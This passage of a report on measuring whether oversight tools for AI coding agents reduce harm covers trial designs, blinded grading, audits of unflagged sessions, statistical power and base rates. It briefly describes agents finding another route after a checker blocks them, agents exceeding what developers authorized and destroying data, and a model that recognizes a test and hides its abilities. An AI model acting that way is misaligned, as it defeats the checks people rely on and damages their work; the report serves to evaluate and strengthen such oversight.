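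Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, warn that this design is more open to bias than giving the tool to half the groups at once. Most data with the tool come from late in the trial and most data without it from early on, so an analysis that misjudges how outcomes were changing anyway will misestimate the tool's effect. The risk is greatest with a few dissimilar groups. It is especially serious for AI agents, because a better model released in April could cut incidents in every team and make the tool look effective.

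The best protection is to compare teams with and without the tool in the same month. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* calls this a vertical comparison and notes that it preserves the randomization, unlike comparing each team with its own past.

*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) shows that the estimated effect of adopting AI depends on the method of analysis. It simulated 5,000 software teams, many of which adopted AI at different times. The simulation also ran each team without AI, so the true effect was known. Adoption raised the share of software releases that failed by 4.14 percentage points. Comparing adopters before and after adoption gave 4.53 points, because defects were becoming more common anyway. A common regression method gave 3.82, because it tends to underestimate effects that grow after adoption. A method that used teams that never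 adopted AI as controls gave 4.33, with an interval that included the true value.

The order in which teams get the checker has to be random because managers would otherwise tend to start with the keenest team or the one with the most incidents. *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* (Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues, 2015) discusses a hospital study whose investigators decided, for ethical and logistical reasons, not to randomize the wards. The paper points out that randomization rules out systematically biased allocation. Ideally, teams also shouldn't know their start date, because a team that knows it will get the checker in May might put off its riskiest agent work until then. However, *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* accepts that teams may need to know the date to prepare.

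Anthropic could use this design with its Enterprise customers. In October 2026 it wrote that administrators would get an email before auto mode became the default for their organizations. It could switch organizations on several dates, in random order, and compare rates of serious harm between those that had switched and those still waiting.

### Random encouragement

If everyone already has access to a tool, a company may not be able to withhold it, but it can still randomize something that makes people more likely to use it, such as an invitation or the default setting. Suppose 1,000 developers can all use a checker, and the company turns it on by default for a random 500. In that group, 80% use it, compared with 30% of the others, and there are 12 incidents per 100 developers instead of 15. For every 100 developers, the default led 50 more to use the checker and prevented 3 incidents,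 so the checker prevented about 6 incidents per 100 developers who used it because of the default.

That calculation assumes the encouragement affects harm only through the tool. A default setting probably meets this condition, but an email about the dangers of AI agents probably doesn't, because it could make people more careful even if they don't turn the checker on.

An encouragement experiment fails when few people respond to the encouragement. Yeng and colleagues call their hospital study a randomized encouragement experiment, but of the approximately 830 staff they assigned, only 82 completed a questionnaire, 40 of whom got the version with the message. If the message lowered clicking by 21 percentage points among the tenth of its group who saw it, the whole group's click rate would fall by only about 2 points. Comparing only the people who answered avoids this dilution, but the sample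 is then tiny, and the comparison is fair only if the same kinds of people answered both versions.

### Recording decisions without enforcing them

A company can also test a checker in shadow mode, where the checker classifies each action and logs the result while the existing safeguard determines which actions go ahead. Graders then examine a random sample of the actions the checker would have blocked and another of those it would have allowed. The company can use these samples to estimate the checker's false-alarm and miss rates on real work. The estimates cover dangerous actions that nobody noticed at the time, which Anthropic's 52 real cases left out.

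Silent recording can't show what the agent would have done after a block. To find that out, the company can take the sessions in which the checker would block something and enforce its blocks in a random half of them. The random assignment has to cover the whole session, because otherwise an agent that tried again after a block would get another chance of being let through.

Some actions are too dangerous to let through for the sake of an experiment. Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve one category of actions, which covers sending code or passwords to outsiders, and customers can add their own rules. A trial could block everything in such a category and randomize only the rest. *From Delegation to Action Approval* also recommends checkpoints that let developers undo what an agent has done, which would make more kinds of action safe enough to include in the trial.

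Suppose the checker would block an action in 500 sessions, and in 100 of them the action falls under the strict limits. The company enforces the block in 200 of the remaining sessions and only records it in the other 200. Suppose damage occurs in 30 of the sessions without enforcement and in 18 of the sessions with it, because the agent found another route in those 18. Enforcement then prevented 12 cases of damage in 200 sessions. The comparison wouldn't measure the effect of blocking in the 100 sessions with the most dangerous actions, where the checker may matter most.

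### A trial of a checker on coding agents

Suppose a company has 900 developers who use coding agents and approve the agents' actions through permission prompts. The company is considering an automated checker and plans a 12-week trial with three groups of 300 developers. The first group keeps the current prompts and any rules the developers have already set. The second has the same prompts plus a fixed list of about 30 forbidden commands, which takes an engineer an afternoon to write. In the third, the checker replaces the prompts. No agent in the trial gets credentials for the company's backups, so most damage to its data should be repairable.

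The company assigns a setting to each developer rather than each session, so that nobody can keep starting new sessions until they get the setting they want. Within each team, it matches developers who let agents run without approval about equally often in the previous month, then randomly divides them between the study groups. If an agent deletes a colleague's work, the company counts the harm in the group of the developer who was running the agent, not the colleague's.

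The primary outcome is the number of serious unrequested harms per 100 developers over the 12 weeks. A harm is serious if it exposes confidential data or takes more than an hour to repair, and unrequested if the developer neither asked for the action that caused it nor clearly agreed to it. Harms are counted per developer rather than per session because the checker may change how many sessions developers run and how long they last. The company also reports harms per finished task, in case developers with the checker finish more tasks.

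Graders decide what counts as a serious unrequested harm without knowing which group a session came from. The company gives them only the user's messages, the commands that ran and a list of what changed as a result. A transcript could still reveal the group after permission prompts and denial messages are removed, because an agent that suddenly changes its approach has probably just been blocked. Two people grade each session independently, and a third settles disagreements. Afterwards, the graders guess which group each session came from. If they are right much more often than one time in three, the blinding has failed, and the company should report that.

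An intervention that prevents harm is only worthwhile if developers can still get their work done. The company therefore grades a random sample of refused actions in every group to see how many were harmless. It also counts finished tasks, abandoned sessions and the time developers spend on prompts or on getting around blocks. Before the trial, it decides how much lost work it would accept, say 3% fewer finished tasks, and requires the whole 95% interval for the loss to fall below that limit. A trial that finds no significant loss may have been too small to detect one. Yan set no such limit in advance and so, correctly, does not claim that the permission designs were equally good at letting necessary actions through.

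The company writes an analysis plan before anyone is assigned, and deposits a dated copy where it can't edit it. It specifies the comparison between the checker and the list as the main one, because it would otherwise use the list. It also sets the end date, defines serious harm, and specifies how the analysis will handle developers who leave, any subgroups it will examine, and how it will correct for multiple comparisons. In Yan's study, people who wrote standing rules blocked 14.5 points less overreach than people whose assistant used a model to review actions, with a 95% interval from 3.2 to 25.8 points. That difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

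Finally, the plan states what result would lead the company to buy the checker, for example at least 25% fewer serious harms than with the list and an acceptable loss of work. Without such a rule, managers who already like the product can find support for it in almost any result.

### Finding the harm that nobody reported

The count of serious harms depends on how well the company searches for them, and the search would differ between groups if the checker's denials helped decide which sessions get flagged. The company therefore removes the denials after the sessions end, runs one separate monitor over all the sessions, and sorts them by how suspicious they look. Graders read every flagged session and a random sample of the others.

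For each category, the company divides the number of sessions by the number graders read, then multiplies the result by the number of harmful sessions they found. It adds these figures to estimate the total. If graders read one session in 30, each harmful session they find counts as 30. The table shows an invented result with 20,000 sessions in each group. For simplicity, each harmful session contains one serious harm, and each category is the same size in every group.

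| Sessions in each group | Read | Current prompts | Prompts and list | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 flagged | 400 | 60 found | 45 found | 24 found |
| 1,600 mildly suspicious | 800 | 10 found, so about 20 | 11 found, so about 22 | 16 found, so about 32 |
| 18,000 others | 600 | 1 found, so about 30 | 1 found, so about 30 | 1 found, so about 30 |
| Estimated total | | 110 | 97 | 86 |

Among flagged sessions, the checker appears to cut harm by 60% compared with the current prompts. Across all sessions, the estimated reduction is 22% compared with the current prompts and 11% compared with the list. The gap between flagged sessions and all sessions would arise if the monitor and the checker recognized the same kinds of danger, because the monitor would then tend to miss the same harm the checker missed.

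The last category also shows how imprecise an audit can be. One more harmful session among the 600 would raise a group's total by 30, enough to reverse the ranking.

Graders also miss some harm. The company can measure how much by secretly mixing transcripts with known harm into the ones they grade. If the graders overlook 3 of 20, they are probably missing about 15% of similar harm, though the range around that estimate is wide.

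All of this requires records, but only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited their agents' actions. Many teams would therefore have to start logging before they could run an audit.

### Why developers who switch the checker off still count

Some of the 300 developers assigned to the checker will switch it off. Leaving them out of the analysis would probably skew the results, because they are unlikely to be typical. A developer doing risky work on live systems will meet more blocks than one correcting spelling mistakes, and so has more reason to turn the checker off.

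Suppose the checker has no effect. In each group, 240 developers do fairly safe work and cause 24 serious harms, while 60 do risky work and cause 36. Every group therefore has 20 harms per 100 developers. If the 60 risky developers in the checker group switch it off and the company drops them from the analysis, that group will have 24 harms among 240 developers, or 10 per 100, and the checker will seem to have halved the harm. The company can't fix this by dropping similar developers from the other groups, because they had no checker to switch off, so nobody knows which of them would have done so.

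Counting all 300 keeps the groups comparable and measures the effect of adopting the checker. The main analysis at UC San Diego Health did the same with everyone assigned to training. If a checker stops every dangerous action but annoys a fifth of the staff into disabling it, its catch rate overstates how good a product it is.

The company may also want to know what the checker does for people who keep it on. If assignment to the checker prevents 4 harms per 100 developers and 80% keep it on, the checker prevents 4 / 0.8, or 5, harms per 100 of those users. This assumes that assignment had no effect on the other 20%, which could be wrong here because someone who turns off the checker may end up with neither the checker nor prompts and do more damage than before.

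### The objection to withholding protection

A developer in a control group might lose a week's work to a command that the checker would have stopped. The company could have given that developer the checker but decided at random who got it. Customers whose data the agents handle may also be at risk, and they never agreed to take part in the study.

If the company already knows that the checker works, the objection to making some groups wait for it is decisive. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that when a rollout's main purpose is measurement, making some groups wait is ethically justified only if there is equipoise, meaning real doubt about whether the intervention is better.

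With agent oversight, there is usually real doubt about whether an intervention will reduce harm. A checker can have an excellent catch rate in tests and still increase harm if people stop watching their agents. *Developing the ethics of implementation research in health* describes a similar situation in medicine, where researchers may know that a drug works but not whether a new program for delivering it will work in a particular place. The paper argues that this narrower doubt can justify a study. Giving everyone an untested checker is also an experiment on the staff, but the company will learn very little from it.

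Randomizing the order of a rollout deals with much of what remains, provided the company couldn't have installed the tool everywhere at once. Some teams have to wait anyway, and a lottery is at least as fair as a manager's preference. *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials* (Prost, Binik and colleagues, 2015) examines three claims that proponents usually make for staggered trials: they are convenient, everyone gets the benefit, and people accept them more readily. The second claim has exceptions. *Ethical issues in the design and conduct of stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials* points out that when new participants join at each stage, some never receive the intervention. For example, a developer who leaves in March never gets a checker that reaches their team in June. Promising the tool to everyone is also a problem if it turns out to do harm, so the company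 should reserve the right to halt the rollout.

Another reply is to compare two active tools. The company in the example could drop the group that gets only the current prompts and test the checker against the list, so that everyone gets something new. It would still learn whether the checker is worth its price, but if the two tools performed the same, it wouldn't know whether either had helped.

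A stopping rule limits how long anyone stays in a group that is doing badly. Someone outside the project checks the results on dates fixed in advance and can end the trial, as happened with the heart drugs in CAST. Repeated checks produce extra false positives, so stopping at an early check should require much stronger evidence, such as a p-value below 0.001. The rule can allow stopping sooner for harm than for benefit, because a trial stopped early for benefit tends to overestimate it. A single very serious incident should pause the trial regardless of the statistics.

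The developers also need protection from the trial, since graders will be reading records of their mistakes. UC San Diego Health assured its staff that their phishing-test results would not affect their employment, and its security, legal and research compliance teams approved the work. Ho and colleagues argue that their analysis added little risk because the tests were already routine, and that staff stood to gain whether or not the training worked. A company that already logs its agents' sessions could make much the same argument, though letting unproven safeguards decide what agents can run is riskier than withholding phishing training.

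### Matching claims to evidence

A company can make some true claims about its product without running a 12-week trial. The table lists the minimum evidence needed to justify each of four common claims.

| Claim | Minimum study | What the company should report |
|---|---|---|
| "Detects known cases" | A test on recorded or invented dangerous actions and on harmless ones that resemble them | Miss rate, false-alarm rate and whether the developer used the cases to improve the tool |
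| "Detects unseen cases" | The same test on new cases that somebody else wrote or collected, with no changes to the tool afterwards | Results for the unseen cases alone |
| "Reduces harmful actions in use" | Random assignment in ordinary work, against a stated alternative, with blind grading and an audit of unflagged sessions | Harmful actions among everyone assigned, and lost work |
| "Reduces harm" | The same kind of trial with actual damage as the primary outcome | Damage left after any recovery, per year and per finished task |

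A randomized staggered rollout or encouragement design can also support either of the last two claims if it measures the right outcome. Paired reruns and planted tests can't do so at any size, because nobody is doing ordinary work in a paired rerun and nothing can go wrong in a planted test.

The last two claims differ because many harmful actions, such as deleting files that have a backup, do no lasting damage. The trial in the example counts only harms that expose data or take more than an hour to repair. It could therefore support a claim that the intervention reduces such harms, but not a claim about rare disasters, because 900 developers might not cause any in 12 weeks.

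By this scale, Anthropic's March tests of auto mode support the claim that it detects known cases, because Anthropic had used the 52 real cases to develop the classifier. Apollo Research's second set of attacks is evidence that it also detects unseen cases, but the evidence would be stronger with a separate miss rate. The lower rate of serious harm in flagged auto mode sessions comes from ordinary use, but users had chosen the mode themselves. Dai and Wang's rules reduced abnormal actions on tasks that weren't used to write them, but those tasks came from the same collection, so the rules may work less well against new kinds of trap.

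In December 2026, two searches of a preprint archive and one of the web found no published trial that randomly assigned an agent oversight tool in ordinary use. A longer search might find one, and companies may have run such trials without publishing them.

Of the studies found, Yan's comes closest to a convincing design. It assigned most participants at random and fixed its outcomes, exclusions and statistical models in advance. The appendix gives separate results for the randomly assigned participants. But the assistant followed a script, the session took about 11 minutes, and no real account was at risk.

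## How much data a convincing result needs

A randomized trial on real accounts would avoid the main weaknesses of Yan's study but could still be too small to detect a useful effect. Statistical power is the chance that a study finds a statistically significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. A trial with 80% power to detect a halving of harm will miss a true halving one time in five. Power rises with the number of subjects and the size of the effect. For the same percentage reduction, power falls as harm becomes rarer, because there are fewer harmful events to compare.

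### From common clicks to rare harm

The number of subjects needed in each of two equal groups is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the rate of harm without the tool and p₂ the rate with it. For the usual two-sided 5% threshold, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power z₂ is 0.84, which makes the squared term about 7.85, and for 90% power z₂ is 1.28, which makes it about 10.5. With unequal groups, the smaller one matters most, as in Rozema and Davis's trial.

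Ho and colleagues calculated that 2,095 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference if the control group's failure rate was between 10% and 50%. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45%, the hardest case in that range, requires almost exactly that many people per group, but detecting a fall from 10% to 5% requires only about 580. Allowing for three comparisons raised the number needed to 2,693 per group, and the UC San Diego trial had about 3,950.

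However, the trial found a difference of only 1.7 percentage points. Detecting a fall from 13.8% to 12.1% with 90% power would take about 8,200 people per group if each got one email. The trial could detect such a small effect because it sent each employee eight emails and could combine four trained groups.

Serious harm from AI agents is much rarer than clicking. Suppose it occurs in 1 session in 10,000 and a tool halves it. For 80% power, each group needs

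7.85 × (0.0001 + 0.00005) / 0.00005² = 471,000 sessions.

In that many sessions, we would expect about 47 harmful ones without the tool and 24 with it. The number of harmful sessions needed is almost the same however rare the harm is, so harm that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many sessions. Detecting a 25% reduction requires about 220 harmful sessions in the control group.

By this standard, the 12-week trial with 900 developers is too small. The company planned to buy the checker if it led to at least 25% fewer serious harms than the fixed list, but the list group had only an estimated 97 serious harms. Even if graders found every harm, the trial would have less than a 50% chance of a significant result if the checker cut harm by 25%. At the same rate of harm, the trial would have to run for about 27 weeks to meet the standard.

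The rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption. The closest measurement is from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which found 11 cases of damage that was hard to reverse in 20,574 real coding-agent sessions, or about 1 in 1,900. At that rate, detecting a halving of the rate would take about 88,000 sessions per group. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers counted only problems that developers complained about in the chat. It could also be lower, because an AI model rated the severity, and its ratings matched the experts' only 64% of the time.

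Common safety benchmarks are too small to reliably detect a halving of even a 1% harm rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes 4,670 prompts per model. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts and 59% power, even with a more lenient one-sided threshold.

### What zero failures means

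If each attempt has a chance p of failing, the chance of no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the upper 95% limit on the failure rate when no failures occur. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for samples of more than 30. Trajectory Labs' 720 attacks without a success therefore put an upper limit of about 0.4% on the attack success rate, if the attempts were independent. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success in more than 95% of such tests.

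The limit is not an estimate of the failure rate. A checker with no failures in 100 attempts has a limit of 3%, while one with none in 1,000 has a limit of 0.3%, but the first may be just as good and only less tested. For similar reasons, *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule to compare interventions can lead to incoherent assessments.

A failure rate of 0.4% could also be too high if an attacker can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, the attacker would have a one in three chance of at least one success. The risk grows faster if a failed attempt doesn't erase earlier progress. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps, each tested ten times without a success. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results support a claim that the agent has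 at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its completed steps, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts.

### When repeated runs add little

Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If an agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the reruns add no information, and the upper limit is 3/72, or about 4%.

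Something close to this happened in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which recreated ten incidents in which agents had destroyed data. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both repeated one of the deletions in every session. In the other nine incidents, neither caused harm in any of its 27 sessions. If the researchers had happened to leave out that one incident, both products would have had a perfect record. The upper limit from 27 independent sessions is about 11%, but from nine scenarios it is about 28%. (With so few cases, one has to solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 exactly.)

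Most agents are neither perfectly consistent nor completely random. The usual correction divides the number of runs by the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation that comes from differences between scenarios. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Kish's work on surveys in 1965.

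Even a small correlation can increase the number of runs needed. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) used 36 facts with ten runs each and measured a correlation of 0.077, which raised the runs needed per group from 97 to 164. Mustahsan and colleagues found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA. The table applies these values to 72 scenarios run ten times each.

| Correlation | Independent runs that 720 runs are worth | Upper limit after no failures |
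|---|---|---|
| 0 (reruns are independent) | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.077 | 425 | 0.7% |
| 0.30 | 195 | 1.5% |
| 0.77 | 91 | 3.3% |
| 1 (reruns are identical) | 72 | 4.2% |

Kaur points out that this use of the design effect is only an approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own failure rate. For correlations of 0.30 and 0.77, that model gives limits of about 1.0% and 2.4%. A larger problem is that the correlation can't be measured from a test with no failures, because the results don't vary. A cautious buyer should therefore use the 4% limit unless other tests of the same agent show that its failures vary between reruns.

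Asking an AI grader to rate an item repeatedly has the same drawback. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item by one model provided only as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings.

Sessions in ordinary use are not independent either. Tang and colleagues found problems in 52% of sessions that followed a problem session in the same code repository, compared with 34% of other sessions. Suppose a trial assigns the tool by developer, each developer runs 500 sessions, and the correlation between one developer's sessions is just 0.001. The design effect is 1.5, so the trial needs about 706,000 sessions per group instead of 471,000.

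### How rarity affects a checker's usefulness

The rarity of dangerous actions also affects what share of a checker's blocks are correct. Suppose a checker evaluates a million actions, 100 of them dangerous. With the 17% miss rate and 0.4% false-alarm rate from Anthropic's March tests of auto mode, it blocks 83 dangerous actions and about 4,000 harmless ones, so about 2% of its blocks are correct.

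Anthropic measured the two error rates, though the first comes from only 52 cases and the second from its own employees' work. Nobody has measured how often actions in ordinary use are dangerous, so the rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption. The table shows how much the results depend on it.

| Dangerous actions | Correct blocks per million actions | False blocks per million actions | Share of blocks that are correct |
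|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

Researchers usually test monitors on data in which danger is far more common than in real use. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87% of the test runs were failures, and 97% to 99% of the detector's flags were correct. If 1% of runs failed, about 6% of its flags would be correct.

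The value of a checker whose alarms are mostly false depends on how much trouble each false alarm causes. In auto mode, a blocked agent usually looks for another way to do the task, so 4,000 false blocks in a million actions may be acceptable if the checker also stops 83 dangerous ones. With a monitor, a person has to read each alert, and 4,083 alerts at five minutes each would take 340 hours. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) also cites research suggesting that repeated false warnings make people trust a monitor less and respond to it less often.

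False alarms can also hide a tool's effect if an AI model counts the harmful sessions. Suppose each group has a million sessions, with 100 harmful ones in the control group and 50 in the group with the tool. The model finds them all but also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions, or about 1,000 per group. The trial then compares about 1,100 flagged sessions with 1,050, so harm seems to fall by less than 5% when it halved. People therefore have to check the sessions that the model flags.

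### Learning from less data

A company that can't collect half a million sessions per group can still learn something from fewer, but every shortcut adds an assumption.

Planting dangerous commands as tests gives reviewers more of them to catch. If reviewers miss 40% of planted commands with one version of a prompt and 20% with another, about 80 planted commands per group are enough to detect the difference with 80% power. The company has to assume that reviewers would respond to real dangers as they do to planted ones, but the radiologists' results suggest that they would miss more of the real ones.

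Counting near misses and minor damage also provides more events. A trial could use a severity scale like Anthropic's to compare damage of every severity, not only the worst. In Tang and colleagues' data, 1,361 cases of damage were easy to reverse, more than a hundred times the number that were hard to reverse. This approach assumes that a tool reduces minor and serious damage in about the same proportion.

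The same data give some reason to doubt that. About 76% of the easily reversed damage affected only the code or the task in progress, compared with 1 of the 11 serious cases. Five of the 11 affected external systems, and in most the agent went beyond what the developer had explicitly authorized. A tool that catches coding errors could therefore cut total damage substantially without preventing any of the serious cases. Near misses are more convincing when only luck prevented the harm, such as when an agent deletes a folder that happens to have a backup.

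Companies could also pool their results. If each company had 20,000 sessions per group, 24 companies running the same trial would reach 471,000 per group. Pooling assumes that the tool has a similar effect everywhere and that all the companies define harm in the same way. Each company also needs its own control group, because comparing companies that have the tool with companies that don't would bring back the selection effect in the insurers' data on phishing training. And if all the companies use the same model, one flaw could cause harm at many of them at once, so the pooled sessions would provide less information than the same number of independent sessions.

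Bayesian methods combine new data with a prior, a description of how likely each failure rate seemed beforehand. If every rate seemed equally likely, 720 independent attempts without a failure give an upper limit of about 0.4%, the same as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice when there is no prior information, gives 0.27%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) that such supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting advice, and recommend using whatever real information is available.

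For example, a company might have 2,000 earlier attempts without a failure on a similar agent. Counting them in full would lower the limit to 3/2,720, or 0.11%. This assumes the new agent fails no more often than the old one. If the company is unsure of that, it could count the old attempts as only 500, which gives a limit of 0.25%. The 500 is a judgment, but stating it lets readers see how much of the result comes from the new test.

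### Harm too rare to count

Some harms are so rare and severe that none of these methods can show whether a tool prevents them. Suppose an agent would destroy a hospital's patient records, along with every backup, once in 10 million sessions. Ruling out a higher rate would take 30 million independent sessions without a case. Detecting that a tool halved the rate would take 471 million sessions per group, with about 47 such disasters in the control group. Any responsible stopping rule would end the trial after the first disaster, and developers would have replaced the agent long before the trial reached its planned size.

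Laboratory tests avoid the damage but are still too small to distinguish between low rates of harm. Kaur considers a test of 100,000 prompts that finds no harm, and compares a given rate of harm with half that rate. If the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000, the result reduces the odds in favor of it by less than half.

One way around this is to divide a disaster into steps, measure each separately and multiply the chances. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the result can be badly wrong when one hidden factor affects more than one step. If an agent has a 1% chance of succeeding at each of two steps, multiplying gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. But if a hidden factor is present in 1% of cases and makes both steps succeed, the chance is 1 in 100.

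Kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet are also hard to count. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next session will contain a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If eight kinds each appeared once in 10,000 test sessions, the chance is about 8 in 10,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a related method that puts an upper limit on this chance. The limit stays valid even if a developer checks it repeatedly and stops testing when it is low enough, but the method assumes that test sessions resemble real use or differ from it in a known way. The limit also covers only how often new failures occur, not how bad they are, so a disaster with a chance of 1 in 10 million would hardly change the total chance of a new failure.

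Evidence about very rare harm therefore has to come partly from other sources. One is a determined search for the problem, if the company knows how often such a search succeeds. Kaur suggests measuring the success rate on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. If the search finds a problem in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, finding nothing lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 50% to 10%. This assumes that the search works as well on the new model as on the reference model, which could be false if the new model recognizes the test and hides what it can do.

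A company can also limit what its agents can damage. If the hospital keeps backups on a system its agents can't reach, an agent that deletes the patient records can't delete the backups. The strength of that protection depends on the access controls, which engineers can inspect and try to break without waiting for a disaster.
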